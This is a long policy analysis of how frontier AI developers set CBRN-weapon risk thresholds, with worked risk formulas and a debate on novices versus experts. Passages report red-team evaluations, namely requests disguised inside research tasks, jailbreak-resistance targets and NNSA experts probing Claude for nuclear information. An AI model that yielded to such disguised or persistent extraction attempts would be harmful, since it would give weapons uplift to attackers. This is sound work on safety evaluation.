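Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell. Only Amazon chose a weapons threshold that concerns untrained people alone, although all four could have copied the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Meta and Microsoft put novices and experts in the same entry tier, and xAI has never specified how skilled an attacker must be. The Frontier Model Forum's claim of consensus covers Amazon, Meta and Microsoft but not xAI, and it leaves out much of the variation.

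### How "reliably" raises Amazon's bar

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has one threshold for CBRN weapons. A model reaches it by giving "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would enable a "non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Amazon will not release a model that reaches the threshold until it has added safeguards, tested them and obtained senior leaders' approval. The company promised to revisit the framework at least once a year but does not appear to have published a revision.

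Most of the other companies consider how much a model improves an attacker's chance of success. Amazon also considers whether the improved chance is high. A fivefold increase in a tiny chance might count as significant, but the attacker still couldn't succeed reliably.

The word demands more of a model the longer the task is. Suppose an attacker must get six steps right, and a model gives an even chance at each. The whole attempt would succeed less than 2% of the time. For it to succeed 80% of the time, the attacker would need a chance of just over 96% at every step:

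> 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016
>
> 0.964⁶ ≈ 0.80

A model that gives useful advice at every stage could therefore still fall far short of Amazon's threshold. The advantage is that the threshold excludes models that do well on written tests but could not get anyone past the practical obstacles. The drawback is that a terrorist needs to succeed only once. If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance of success, about ten would succeed, even though the model had not made success reliable for any of them.

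The attacker in Amazon's framework is also not quite a novice. A "non-subject matter expert" could be an accountant, but also a physicist with a doctorate who has never studied biology. A model could reach the threshold by helping the physicist succeed, even if the accountant would still fail. It is also unclear whether "instruction" covers an AI agent that does much of the work itself. Amazon would presumably count such an agent, but its wording predates much of the recent progress in agents.

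### Outcomes and scenarios at Meta

Meta starts with the harm it wants to prevent. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* lists catastrophic outcomes, uses "threat scenarios" to describe how attackers might cause them, and identifies the abilities a model would need to help. Meta kept this approach in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier policy in April 2026. It first applied the new framework to its model Muse Spark, as the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes.

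The new version has three chemical and biological outcomes.

| Outcome | Attackers | What the model would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact weapons | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex scientific work, or make a low-impact attack more harmful |
| CB 2: spread of high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones | Well-resourced groups with high skill | Obtain a high-impact agent and produce more of it, or upgrade a weaker one |
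| CB 3: new high-impact biological weapons | Highly skilled groups with extensive resources | Develop a new agent meaningfully faster |

All three outcomes lead to the same duty, although the numbering seems to rank novices lowest. A model reaches High, the level at which Meta requires safeguards before release, if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios. A model that was useless to students would reach High if it helped trained virologists produce more of a known agent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds would not cover that model.

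A model reaches a capability threshold by its abilities alone, whereas Meta treats abilities as evidence about a scenario. For the low-skilled cells, it looks for abilities including doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and explaining technical material to non-experts. A model with all of these abilities does not necessarily reach High, because Meta must still judge whether the planned release would make the model "a material factor" in the outcome. It may also consider costs and barriers such as access to a laboratory. The same model could in principle receive different ratings under different release plans.

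Meta argues that outcomes stay the same while models' abilities change, so it can replace its tests without rewriting its aims. Looking at the whole path to an attack also partly answers critics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who think that developers pay too much attention to what one person knows. But this approach requires more judgement than a capability threshold, and outsiders cannot easily check the result because Meta does not publish the full steps in each scenario or define "medium-impact". The two approaches also differ less in practice than in theory, because Meta's main scenario for low-skilled cells is that they "acquire sufficient scientific capabilities", which is close to an ordinary novice threshold.

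The 2026 revision made High easier to reach. Meta had previously asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, a phrase it now defines as being an "essential controlling factor" in the outcome. If a cell could have used any of three similar chatbots, none would have uniquely enabled the attack, but each could have contributed substantially.

Meta relaxed the consequences in the same revision. The measure for High changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for Critical from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's announcement called the new framework "more rigorous", which is fair for the trigger but harder to defend for the consequences. Meta also promised to justify each modification in its change log, but the log lists these changes without reasons.

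Meta's framework has also become more like the other companies' in another way. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum recorded a Meta scenario in which low-skilled cells could "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols. The 2026 version omits that scenario, so Amazon is now the only one of the seven companies whose weapons threshold explicitly requires reliable results.

Meta's framework uses two baselines. It includes an outcome only if attackers could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. But it defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so such a study has the shifting-goalpost problem that the Forum described.

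### Why Microsoft ranks low-skilled attackers highest

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which shares its title with OpenAI's later legal document, has four levels for CBRN weapons. The levels are the same in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the February update:

- **Low:** the model does not answer, or gives only public information.
- **Medium:** it gives an expert with doctoral-level education some help with a known threat.
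- **High:** it meaningfully helps a person with, for example, a STEM education to develop and deliver a known threat, or an expert to do so with a new one.
- **Critical:** it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known threat, or meaningfully helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

This scale is almost the same as the one in OpenAI's 2023 beta framework, but it omits the condition about a full production cycle that needs no people. OpenAI abandoned its scale two months after Microsoft published this one. Microsoft does not credit OpenAI for the levels, but the match is probably not a coincidence.

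The order makes sense if each level reflects how much the model must do. As a made-up illustration, suppose skill is a single number, and a known weapon takes 100 points, a new one 150 and a highly dangerous new one 170. If a layperson has 10 points, a science graduate 30 and an expert 80, the model must supply the rest.

| Person and weapon | Skill needed | Skill the person has | Skill the model must supply | Microsoft's level |
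|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, known weapon | 100 | 80 | 20 | Medium |
| Graduate, known weapon | 100 | 30 | 70 | High |
| Expert, new weapon | 150 | 80 | 70 | High |
| Layperson, known weapon | 100 | 10 | 90 | Critical |
| Expert, highly dangerous new weapon | 170 | 80 | 90 | Critical |

Real skills do not fit on one scale, and different numbers would break the ties. But for any one weapon, the less a person knows, the more the model must contribute. As models improve, they should therefore become useful to experts first, then to graduates and finally to the general public. Tiers that follow this order put laypeople in the highest tier.

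Anthropic and OpenAI order their tiers by who receives the help, but the type of weapon also changes, from known weapons in the novice tier to new ones in the expert tier. Neither company has a tier with safeguards for helping experts with known weapons, the only case in the table that requires less from a model than helping graduates. Among the remaining cases, helping graduates and helping experts make a less dangerous new weapon are tied for requiring the least from a model.

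The two kinds of ladder therefore differ less than they appear to. Microsoft allows models at Medium to be released under its ordinary rules. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, it first requires further review and safeguards when a model can help a science graduate with a known weapon, which is its High tier. The "low-skilled" people in Microsoft's Critical tier have less training than the people the other companies call novices.

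Separating laypeople from graduates makes only a modest difference. At both High and Critical, Microsoft requires safeguards that bring a model down to Low or Medium before release. It could therefore release a product that still gives experts some help with known weapons, as OpenAI could under its beta framework. Microsoft plans much stronger protection against theft at Critical, but admits that security for such models needs further work.

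Microsoft also tests a model's general abilities first, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, and assesses its CBRN risks in depth only if the results are advanced. A specialised model that was strong in biology but ordinary in other ways might not get the in-depth assessment. Microsoft plans to move towards testing for the dangerous abilities directly as such tests improve.

Microsoft's baseline also shifts over time because the company considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download.

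### xAI measures answers, not attackers

xAI began with limits on test scores. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) proposed that Grok's safeguards would be adequate only if the model scored within set limits on several public tests. The limits were placeholders, which xAI intended to settle later.

| Test | Example limit | Scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory skills | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best model 35.4% |
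| WMDP-Bio, on hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA, on repairing laboratory protocols | 50% | Human experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench, on finding errors in protocols | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |

Existing models had already exceeded the first two limits by a wide margin, so a new Grok model could have stayed within them only by refusing many of the questions or having less biological knowledge than competing models. The scores also do not show whom a model would help. A model could match expert virologists on a test and still be of little use to a student who could not follow its answers.

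xAI replaced the draft in August 2025 with its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). In December it published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which set a firm limit based on refusals. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a biology and chemistry set that xAI had developed with SecureBio. The company also used filters to block detailed help with particular steps towards a weapon for everyone except some vetted users. It described the attacker only as a "bad actor".

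xAI's limit was a refusal rate rather than a capability threshold, so it tested whether a model's existing safeguards were good enough, not whether the model needed them. A highly capable model that refused nearly every question would pass, while a weak one that tried to answer them all would fail. The advantage of this approach is that xAI does not have to prove that a model helps novices before adding safeguards, and the same filters also hinder experts.

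But a low answer rate does not show how much a persistent attacker could extract. If each attempt at a question had an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, 20 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one:

> 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

Real attempts are not independent, and xAI also said it tested its safeguards against jailbreaks. Meta combines both kinds of measure. For a model that exceeds its lowest level, one of Meta's example requirements is that the model refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. These figures are looser than xAI's limit, but the questions differ, so the rates are not directly comparable.

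xAI dropped its published number in the June 2026 revision. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) refers to "risk tiers" for each type of danger but does not set them out. Its weapons section mentions only "malicious actors", although its hacking section distinguishes "less sophisticated actors" from well-resourced ones. The company evidently recognises the difference but has not built it into a public weapons threshold. A month later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised the updated frameworks of five companies, including xAI and Meta, for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds.

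xAI still reports its results as refusals. In September, its *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) described tests in which the biotechnology company LatchBio hid dangerous requests inside ordinary-looking research tasks. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model tested to exceed 50% on both. These results give some indication of how well Grok recognises danger, but they do not show whether a novice or an expert would gain more from the tasks it failed to refuse.

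### The seven entry tiers compared

The table shows what appear to have been the companies' entry tiers in early December 2026. For Google, it lists the Tracked Capability Level, the lowest level that brings added safeguards.

| Company | Actor | Degree of help | Baseline | Task | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Significant | None stated | Make or obtain, and use, a known chemical or biological weapon | "Catastrophic damages" |
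| OpenAI | People with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful, enough to enable them | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known chemical or biological threat | Severe, meaning thousands of deaths or comparable harm |
| Google | Low to medium resourced actors, whatever their skill | Enough to create a "material risk" | A world without generative AI | CBRN reference scenarios, not listed | "Significant but not severe" |
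| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill, or highly skilled groups with ample resources | Substantial contribution | No general-purpose AI when choosing outcomes; existing AI allowed in uplift studies | Any of several chemical and biological scenarios | Catastrophic |
| xAI | Any malicious actor | None stated | None stated | Develop, use or spread CBRN weapons | Serious injury to people, property or national security |
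| Microsoft | People with a STEM education, or experts | Meaningful | Current tools, including open models | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat, or a new one for experts | None stated in the threshold |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Material, enough for reliable success | Other public research and tools | Produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | None stated in the threshold |

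Of the seven frameworks, only Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Amazon's start with novices, and Amazon's wording also includes scientists from unrelated fields. Microsoft and Meta cover novices in their entry tiers, but a model can reach either tier by helping only experts. Google classifies attackers by their resources, and xAI does not classify them.

The differences would matter for a model that could help a wealthy team of virologists, but no one else, produce more of a known agent. Meta would have to add safeguards before releasing it. xAI's filters would apply whoever was asking. On a literal reading, the model would not reach the entry tier at any of the other five companies.

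## Why start with novices and not with experts or states?

A team of trained virologists is far more likely to succeed with a weapon than a beginner, yet most of these companies would not add safeguards to a model that helped only such a team with a known agent. The main defence of this choice, called the actor-pool argument, is that there are many more beginners. If a model gives millions of people a slightly better chance of success, the total danger could grow more than if it greatly helps a few thousand specialists.

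### The argument in its defenders' words

Anthropic gave its reason in October 2024, beside its weapons threshold for models that help people with basic technical training. A model that reached the threshold "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause this sort of damage, and Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". In May 2025 the company relied on the same idea when it excluded some insiders from the threats its security standard covers.

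Holden Karnofsky set out the reasoning more fully in two papers. The first, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), was published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation where he was then a visiting scholar. He started from the claim that a person with the right expertise could make certain weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to obtain. That person might also be able to guide a relative novice remotely by exchanging messages, pictures and video. Few people have this expertise, and even fewer want to use it this way. But a model as good as the expert would give every user such an adviser, "greatly multiplying the number of people with the ability" to use a weapon of mass destruction. He cited Esvelt's estimate of 30,000 experts and noted that others might put the number lower.

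Karnofsky also described the attacker more specifically than the companies did. He imagined a college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model would cross his threshold if it gave this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

Karnofsky's second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), looked at which thresholds companies should choose. He observed that companies had published theirs "with little explanation of how they were arrived at" and proposed several criteria. The ability should be one that might emerge fairly soon, the safeguards should be hard to build, and the damage without them should be very high, such as a real possibility of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion. Helping a non-expert with a basic weapon and helping state programmes with advanced ones both met these criteria. He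 listed both and did not argue that novices should come first.

The papers may have influenced Anthropic's wording, or Anthropic may have influenced theirs. The first came out a month before Anthropic adopted its novice threshold. The second described a "moderately resourced state program" less than four months before Anthropic added a threshold for "moderately resourced state programs". The distinctive phrase suggests a connection, but Karnofsky had based his threat models partly on conversations with company staff, so the phrase could have come from them. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His papers are a well-informed account of the reasoning, but not independent support for it.

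### Putting numbers on it

A simple formula makes the argument easier to check:

> added risk per year = the sum, over all groups, of: people × yearly attempts per person × rise in success rate × harm per success

Suppose there are 100 million novices and 30,000 experts, and that each group makes one attempt a year per 10 million members. These figures are all invented except the number of experts, which is Esvelt's.

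| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 million | 30,000 |
| Attempts per year | 10 | 0.003 |
| Success rate without the model | 0.01% | 10% |
| Success rate with the model | 1% | 50% |
| Added successes per year | 0.099 | 0.0012 |

The last row is the number of attempts multiplied by the rise in the success rate:

> 10 × 0.0099 = 0.099
>
> 0.003 × 0.4 = 0.0012

The model adds about one successful attack by a novice every ten years and one by an expert every 830 years. Each expert gains about 40 times as much as each novice, but there are over 3,000 times as many novices.

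The order reverses if an expert's attack does 100 times as much harm as a novice's. If a novice's attack counts as one unit of harm, the figure is then 0.12 for experts and 0.099 for novices. The two figures are equal when an expert's attack is 82.5 times as harmful.

The result also depends on success rates that nobody can measure. Assuming equal harm, novices would add as much risk as experts if the model raised their chance of success from 0.01% to 0.022%. A tiny error in these rates could therefore change which group looks more dangerous, though a defender could reply that this shows how much the size of the group matters.

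Anthropic acknowledged that it was still uncertain how many potential threat actors there were when it first turned on its safeguards against novices. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "the number of potential threat actors" among the uncertainties the company would keep watching. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published at the same time, states that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics".

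### Who would try, and who would persist?

The example assumes that novices and experts are equally likely to attempt an attack. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will end this correlation by giving the loner a virologist's abilities. If he is right, experts attack less often than the example assumes, and the case for starting with novices is stronger.

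Esvelt's evidence is mainly that skilled attackers are rare and become famous. But a small group will produce few attackers even if its members are unusually dangerous. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, there has been one attack by an expert in about 25 years. Among 30,000 experts, that is one attempt a year for every 750,000 people, 13 times the rate in the example. This figure is very rough because it rests on a single case, and Ivins worked on anthrax, while Esvelt was counting people who can assemble viruses. Even at that rate, experts would add 0.016 successes a year, well below the novices' 0.099.

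Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as also acknowledging evidence that many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated". This evidence fits a novice threshold quite well, though it seems to count against the idea that skill and motive rarely go together. A terrorist with an engineering degree but no knowledge of biology is still a novice by Anthropic's definition.

Another weakness of the formula is that it multiplies the average number of attempts by the average rise in success, which works only if attackers can use a model's help as effectively as others in their group. Amodei called a version of this the best objection to his view. Making a weapon might take months even with good advice, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. A biological attack might also infect the attacker, and it does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people.

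If nine of the ten novices who try each year gave up regardless of the help they had, the novices' figure would fall to 0.0099, still eight times the experts'. Amodei replied that impatience is "very flimsy protection", because ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers will prepare for a long time, and one of them would be enough. That is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but a weaker reason to put novices first, since a patient and organised group could also recruit a biologist.

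The number of attempts could also rise. Sandbrink suggested in 2023 that people might be more likely to try if they believed the work had become easier. If attempts by novices doubled to 20 a year, the model would add about 0.199 successes instead of 0.099:

> 20 × 0.01 − 10 × 0.0001 = 0.199

### Is knowledge what novices lack?

Karnofsky's argument depends on the claim that an expert could guide a novice remotely. If a human specialist could not do this, neither could a model that was only as good as the specialist.

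He proposed testing this directly, without waiting for better models. One group of beginners would attempt a safe laboratory task while chatting online with an expert, and another group would attempt it without that help. The results would show which steps are hardest and when advice helps most, and might show whether the whole threat model is sound. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that some such experiments were under way, but that the details were not public.

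Knowledge is also not the only obstacle. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier that remains, though not an absolute one. This could matter more for the ranking than any difference in motive. Suppose the 1% success rate applies only to novices who have a suitable laboratory, and only one would-be attacker in 100 can get one:

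> 10 × 0.01 × 0.0099 = 0.00099

Novices would then add slightly fewer successful attacks than experts, even if each attack were equally harmful. Experts often have access to a laboratory through their jobs, although their colleagues might notice what they were doing.

Karnofsky accepted that restrictions on key materials and services could prevent even someone with expert advice from making some weapons. The actor-pool argument therefore depends partly on how easily people can buy what they need, which AI companies do not control.

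### How much worse would an expert's attack be?

Whether an expert's attack could be 82.5 times as harmful depends mostly on how much harm a novice could do. If a novice's attack killed 1,000 people, an expert's would have to kill 82,500, which is plausible for a contagious disease. But if a novice could start a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, an expert's attack would have to kill roughly 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19.

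The case for starting with novices is much stronger if they could release a contagious agent than if they could manage only crude attacks. The companies' thresholds often put both kinds of attack in the same tier. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, starts at thousands of deaths and has no upper limit.

Karnofsky thought a basic biological weapon could plausibly cause trillions of dollars in damage, based on the cost of COVID-19. He expected a deliberately engineered one could do significantly more, but did not estimate how much. On his account, the harm from the two kinds of attack might differ by much less than a factor of 82.5.

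The formula also understates the danger from experts in one respect, because it counts only a rise in their chance of success. A model might also help them build something worse. If it raised their success rate from 10% to 50% and the harm of each success from 1 unit to 100, the added risk would be about 0.15:

> 0.003 × (0.5 × 100 − 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.15

This is higher than the 0.12 in the earlier example, which assumed that experts could already cause 100 units of harm without the model. A novice threshold does not measure that kind of help.

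### Will defences keep up?

In its 2024 policy, Anthropic set a threshold for weapons but declined to set one for hacking, partly because the abilities that help attackers might turn out to help defenders too. Software companies can use a model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

Amodei gave a reason to expect less of this in biology. A disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly. Karnofsky similarly asked whether damage would stay high after society had reacted. If AI made fraud easier, banks would probably respond to the first losses by improving detection, which would limit later losses. A pandemic, though, could do enormous damage before anyone had time to learn from it.

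However, some defences are so weak that they could improve a great deal. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports legally requiring companies to screen orders, in addition to safeguards on models.

Better defences would also weaken the argument for putting novices first. Screening would probably stop more novices than experts, who are more likely to know a way around it, and vaccines and tests are easier to prepare for known diseases than for new ones. If governments strengthened these protections, a larger share of the remaining risk would come from skilled people and new weapons.

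### Which help was expected to come first?

Companies could also start with novices because they expected models to widen access to existing weapons before helping anyone invent new ones. OpenAI expected this in early 2024. Karnofsky's criteria supported the same starting point. He looked for abilities that might arrive soon, and pictured an AI system as a remote worker who could talk, plan and write code but not do physical tasks. A model could plausibly match one expert adviser before it matched a team of the world's best experts.

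Anthropic's experience fits that prediction. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed novice-tier safeguards, but it did rule out that the model needed those of the next tier.

Models are expected to help experts working on known weapons before they help novices, because the experts need less help. Anthropic predicts that non-experts will need "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of questions over weeks or months. A microbiologist stuck on one step might need only one good answer, which a much weaker model could give. Novices therefore come first only in comparison with people developing new weapons.

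Early help to experts might still add little risk. Suppose a weak model raised their success rate from 10% to 15% and did nothing for novices. All the added risk would come from experts, but it would amount to one extra success every 6,700 years:

> 0.003 × 0.05 = 0.00015

A company that accepted these numbers could reasonably wait for the novice threshold before adding costly safeguards. It would have less reason to wait if experts attacked more often than the example assumes or could cause a pandemic.

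### Is help to novices easier to test?

Novices are easy to recruit, and researchers can give them harmless tasks that resemble the steps in making a known weapon. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes trials that compared novices using Claude with those using tools such as Google or less advanced models. OpenAI was also investing in laboratory studies of how well novices could do harmless tasks.

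Karnofsky formalized this practical concern by asking that each threshold suggest a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run. For the novice threshold, the model would have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Developers could also use more easily run tests of skills that the full task requires, since a model that failed those would almost certainly fail the full task.

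Researchers can also test how much a model helps experts. Karnofsky pointed to the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A similar study could test whether a model raises the staff of an average weapons programme to the level of the best. However, participants would be harder to find than novices, and a successful test involving a new weapon might produce dangerous knowledge.

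For complete attacks, the statistics actually favour testing experts. If 100 novices used the model in the example, each with a 1% chance of success, there would be a 37% chance that none of them succeeded:

> 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A trial with 20 experts in each group would on average produce two successes without the model and ten with it, a difference much easier to detect. Novice trials therefore usually have to measure individual steps, and researchers must then estimate what the results mean for a whole attack. OpenAI admits that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways".

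This is a problem for a threshold like Karnofsky's, which requires about a 10% chance of success. Researchers could detect that success rate in a trial of 100 people. But with ten attempts a year, as in the example, a model at his threshold would already add about one successful attack every year. Because there are so many novices, even small gains are dangerous, and those are the hardest to detect in a trial. Companies would have to act well before they could show that novices succeed.

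### The case for starting with trained people

A company that wanted to start with experts or small trained teams could argue that these groups already have most of what novices lack, including practical skill and often a laboratory, so missing information is more likely to be their last obstacle. Esvelt held roughly this view of trained virologists. Experts and trained teams would also benefit from weaker models than novices would, so a threshold based on them would lead to safeguards sooner.

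The choice of attacker also affects what the safeguards block. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 safeguards mainly to stop people from getting sustained guidance over weeks or months. It acknowledges that they protect less well against threats that require only "relatively small amounts of guidance". It considers those threats less likely, but a specialist with a single difficult question would pose this kind of threat.

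OpenAI makes a similar trade-off. It trains its models to give the public general insights "that support expert understanding" while leaving out the detail a novice would need. This lets scientists use the models for ordinary research, but a trained attacker might need only the general insights. In the same document, OpenAI warns that models could help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats or help "highly skilled actors" create weapons.

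The main objection to an expert threshold is that almost every model would cross it, just as thezvi thought every decent model had probably reached OpenAI's old Medium level by 2025. A company can't use a threshold that all models have crossed to decide which ones need more protection. Someone who wanted strong safeguards on every model might not mind, but the company could require those without a threshold.

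Another objection to starting with experts is that filters strict enough to stop them would also obstruct medical research, because a specialist's dangerous question can look very much like a legitimate one. Karnofsky argued that safeguards should prevent more harm than they cause, counting lost benefits as harm. In the example, the 30,000 experts together make one attempt every 333 years, but the filters would inconvenience all of them throughout that time.

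If companies exempted trusted users, they could apply stricter filters to everyone else without blocking most professional research. Anthropic lets some organisations bypass certain filters after checking that they are legitimate, meet basic security standards and have followed its rules. OpenAI has planned similar access for vetted institutions. But these checks would not stop an attacker inside a respected institution, as Ivins is believed to have been.

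### Why states come later

The formula does not suit governments well. There are fewer than 200 of them, but a single government can run a weapons programme for decades and may build weapons without ever using them. Karnofsky worried that AI would make it easier for several moderately resourced states to develop advanced weapons in secret, because consulting a model is less risky than recruiting a leading scientist. He thought this would increase the danger of war or of an accidental release, either of which could cause harm even if no government intended to start a pandemic.

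States are much harder to stop, which gives companies a practical reason to leave them until later. Karnofsky noted that safeguards for this threshold might have to withstand state-backed efforts to trick a model or steal it. In 2025, according to Time, Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to theft by states, and it aimed to have adequate defences by the time it needed the next safety level. A company that had made help to states its first trigger might have had to stop work on a model until it had security that did not yet exist.

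That explains why companies would choose an easier requirement first, but it does not show that states are less dangerous. Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about large, established actors than about small groups. He is mainly concerned that large actors could use AI to seize or hold power through surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons. A weapons tier based on CBRN does not cover these uses.

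### Does one group have to come first?

The formula adds up the risk from every group, so it gives no reason to choose only one. A company could add safeguards as soon as a model significantly helped either novices or trained teams, as Meta does. Leaving out a group is reasonable only if that group adds little to the total risk.

In the original example, experts with known weapons account for about 1% of the added successes, so a company could leave them out and miss very little. But if only one novice attacker in 100 could get a laboratory, experts would account for more than half.

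## Does a novice tier fit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons?

Companies and researchers have argued for putting novices first mostly with disease in mind. A contagious agent spreads by itself, so someone who knows how to make one may need little else to do enormous harm. An attacker needs different things to use chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A novice tier suits a weapon only if missing knowledge is the main obstacle and the possible harm is very large, and biological weapons come closest to meeting both.

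| Obstacle | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Often the main obstacle, though experts dispute how much advice helps | Considerable | Modest for a crude device | Considerable, and partly secret |
| Materials | Vary by agent | Many have industrial uses; governments control some | The main obstacle | The main obstacle |
| Equipment and money | Moderate | Grow with the size of the attack | Small | Industrial plants |
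| Secrecy | Fairly easy for a small team | Harder as quantities grow | Hardest while acquiring the source | Very hard, even for states |
| Harm a small group could do | Up to a pandemic | Usually tens of deaths, possibly many more | Few deaths, great disruption | Destruction of a city centre, if it somehow obtained a weapon |

These are broad judgements, but a simple formula shows why the main obstacle matters:

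> chance of success = chance of getting the materials × chance of using them successfully

In a made-up example, a model raises a novice's chance of using the materials successfully from 1% to 50%. If one novice in ten can get the materials, the overall chance of success rises by 4.9 percentage points. If only one in a million can, the same advice adds 100,000 times less:

> 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049
>
> 0.000001 × 0.49 = 0.00000049

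### Nuclear weapons and the states that can build them

Even with perfect instructions, a novice would lack the fissile material a nuclear weapon needs, which is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing it takes large plants and years of work, and most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on this rather than on designing the bomb. Governments guard their stocks closely, and international inspectors track much of the material in civilian use.

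Design knowledge was less scarce than fissile material even in the 1960s, when the young physicists in Lawrence Livermore's Nth Country Experiment produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. But a working weapon takes much more than a paper design, and OpenAI describes the information and expertise needed to build one as "significant, and classified". Lack of knowledge is therefore an obstacle too, but removing it would mainly help people who already have fissile material or can make it, which in practice means governments. A state with its own enrichment plant might use a model to solve engineering problems faster, or to avoid recruiting foreign specialists whose travel could attract attention.

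OpenAI's description of the nuclear danger fits a government better than a novice. It covers a model that could "enable or significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected", and it does not mention the attacker's training. Speed and secrecy matter greatly to a government that must hide a weapons programme for years. However, "access" could include theft or smuggling, which terrorists might attempt.

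### Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration

A private company cannot easily test a model for nuclear risks, because its staff may not be allowed to see the information needed to check the answers. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's experts tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

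After a year of these tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear energy and medicine. Because the agency could not share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

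These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since all the errors were missed harmful prompts:

> (1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

Requests for help with a bomb are probably much rarer in real use than in the test. Suppose Claude's users had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and ten harmful ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the harmless conversations, it would produce 100 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. A test with at most a few hundred harmless prompts could not rule out an error rate that low.

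Anthropic found false alarms once it began monitoring a share of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed events. A second tool, which summarised flagged conversations in groups, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but a government's engineers would probably ask subtler questions than the testers did.

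When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described its task as distinguishing a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. Such a spy would hardly be a novice, but the classifier responds to the subject of a conversation rather than the user's skill. Anthropic could therefore add it without first showing that Claude helped people with basic training. The company also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum for other companies to use. Anthropic's account omits what the agency learned about Claude's nuclear knowledge, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger was.

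### Radiological weapons and unguarded sources

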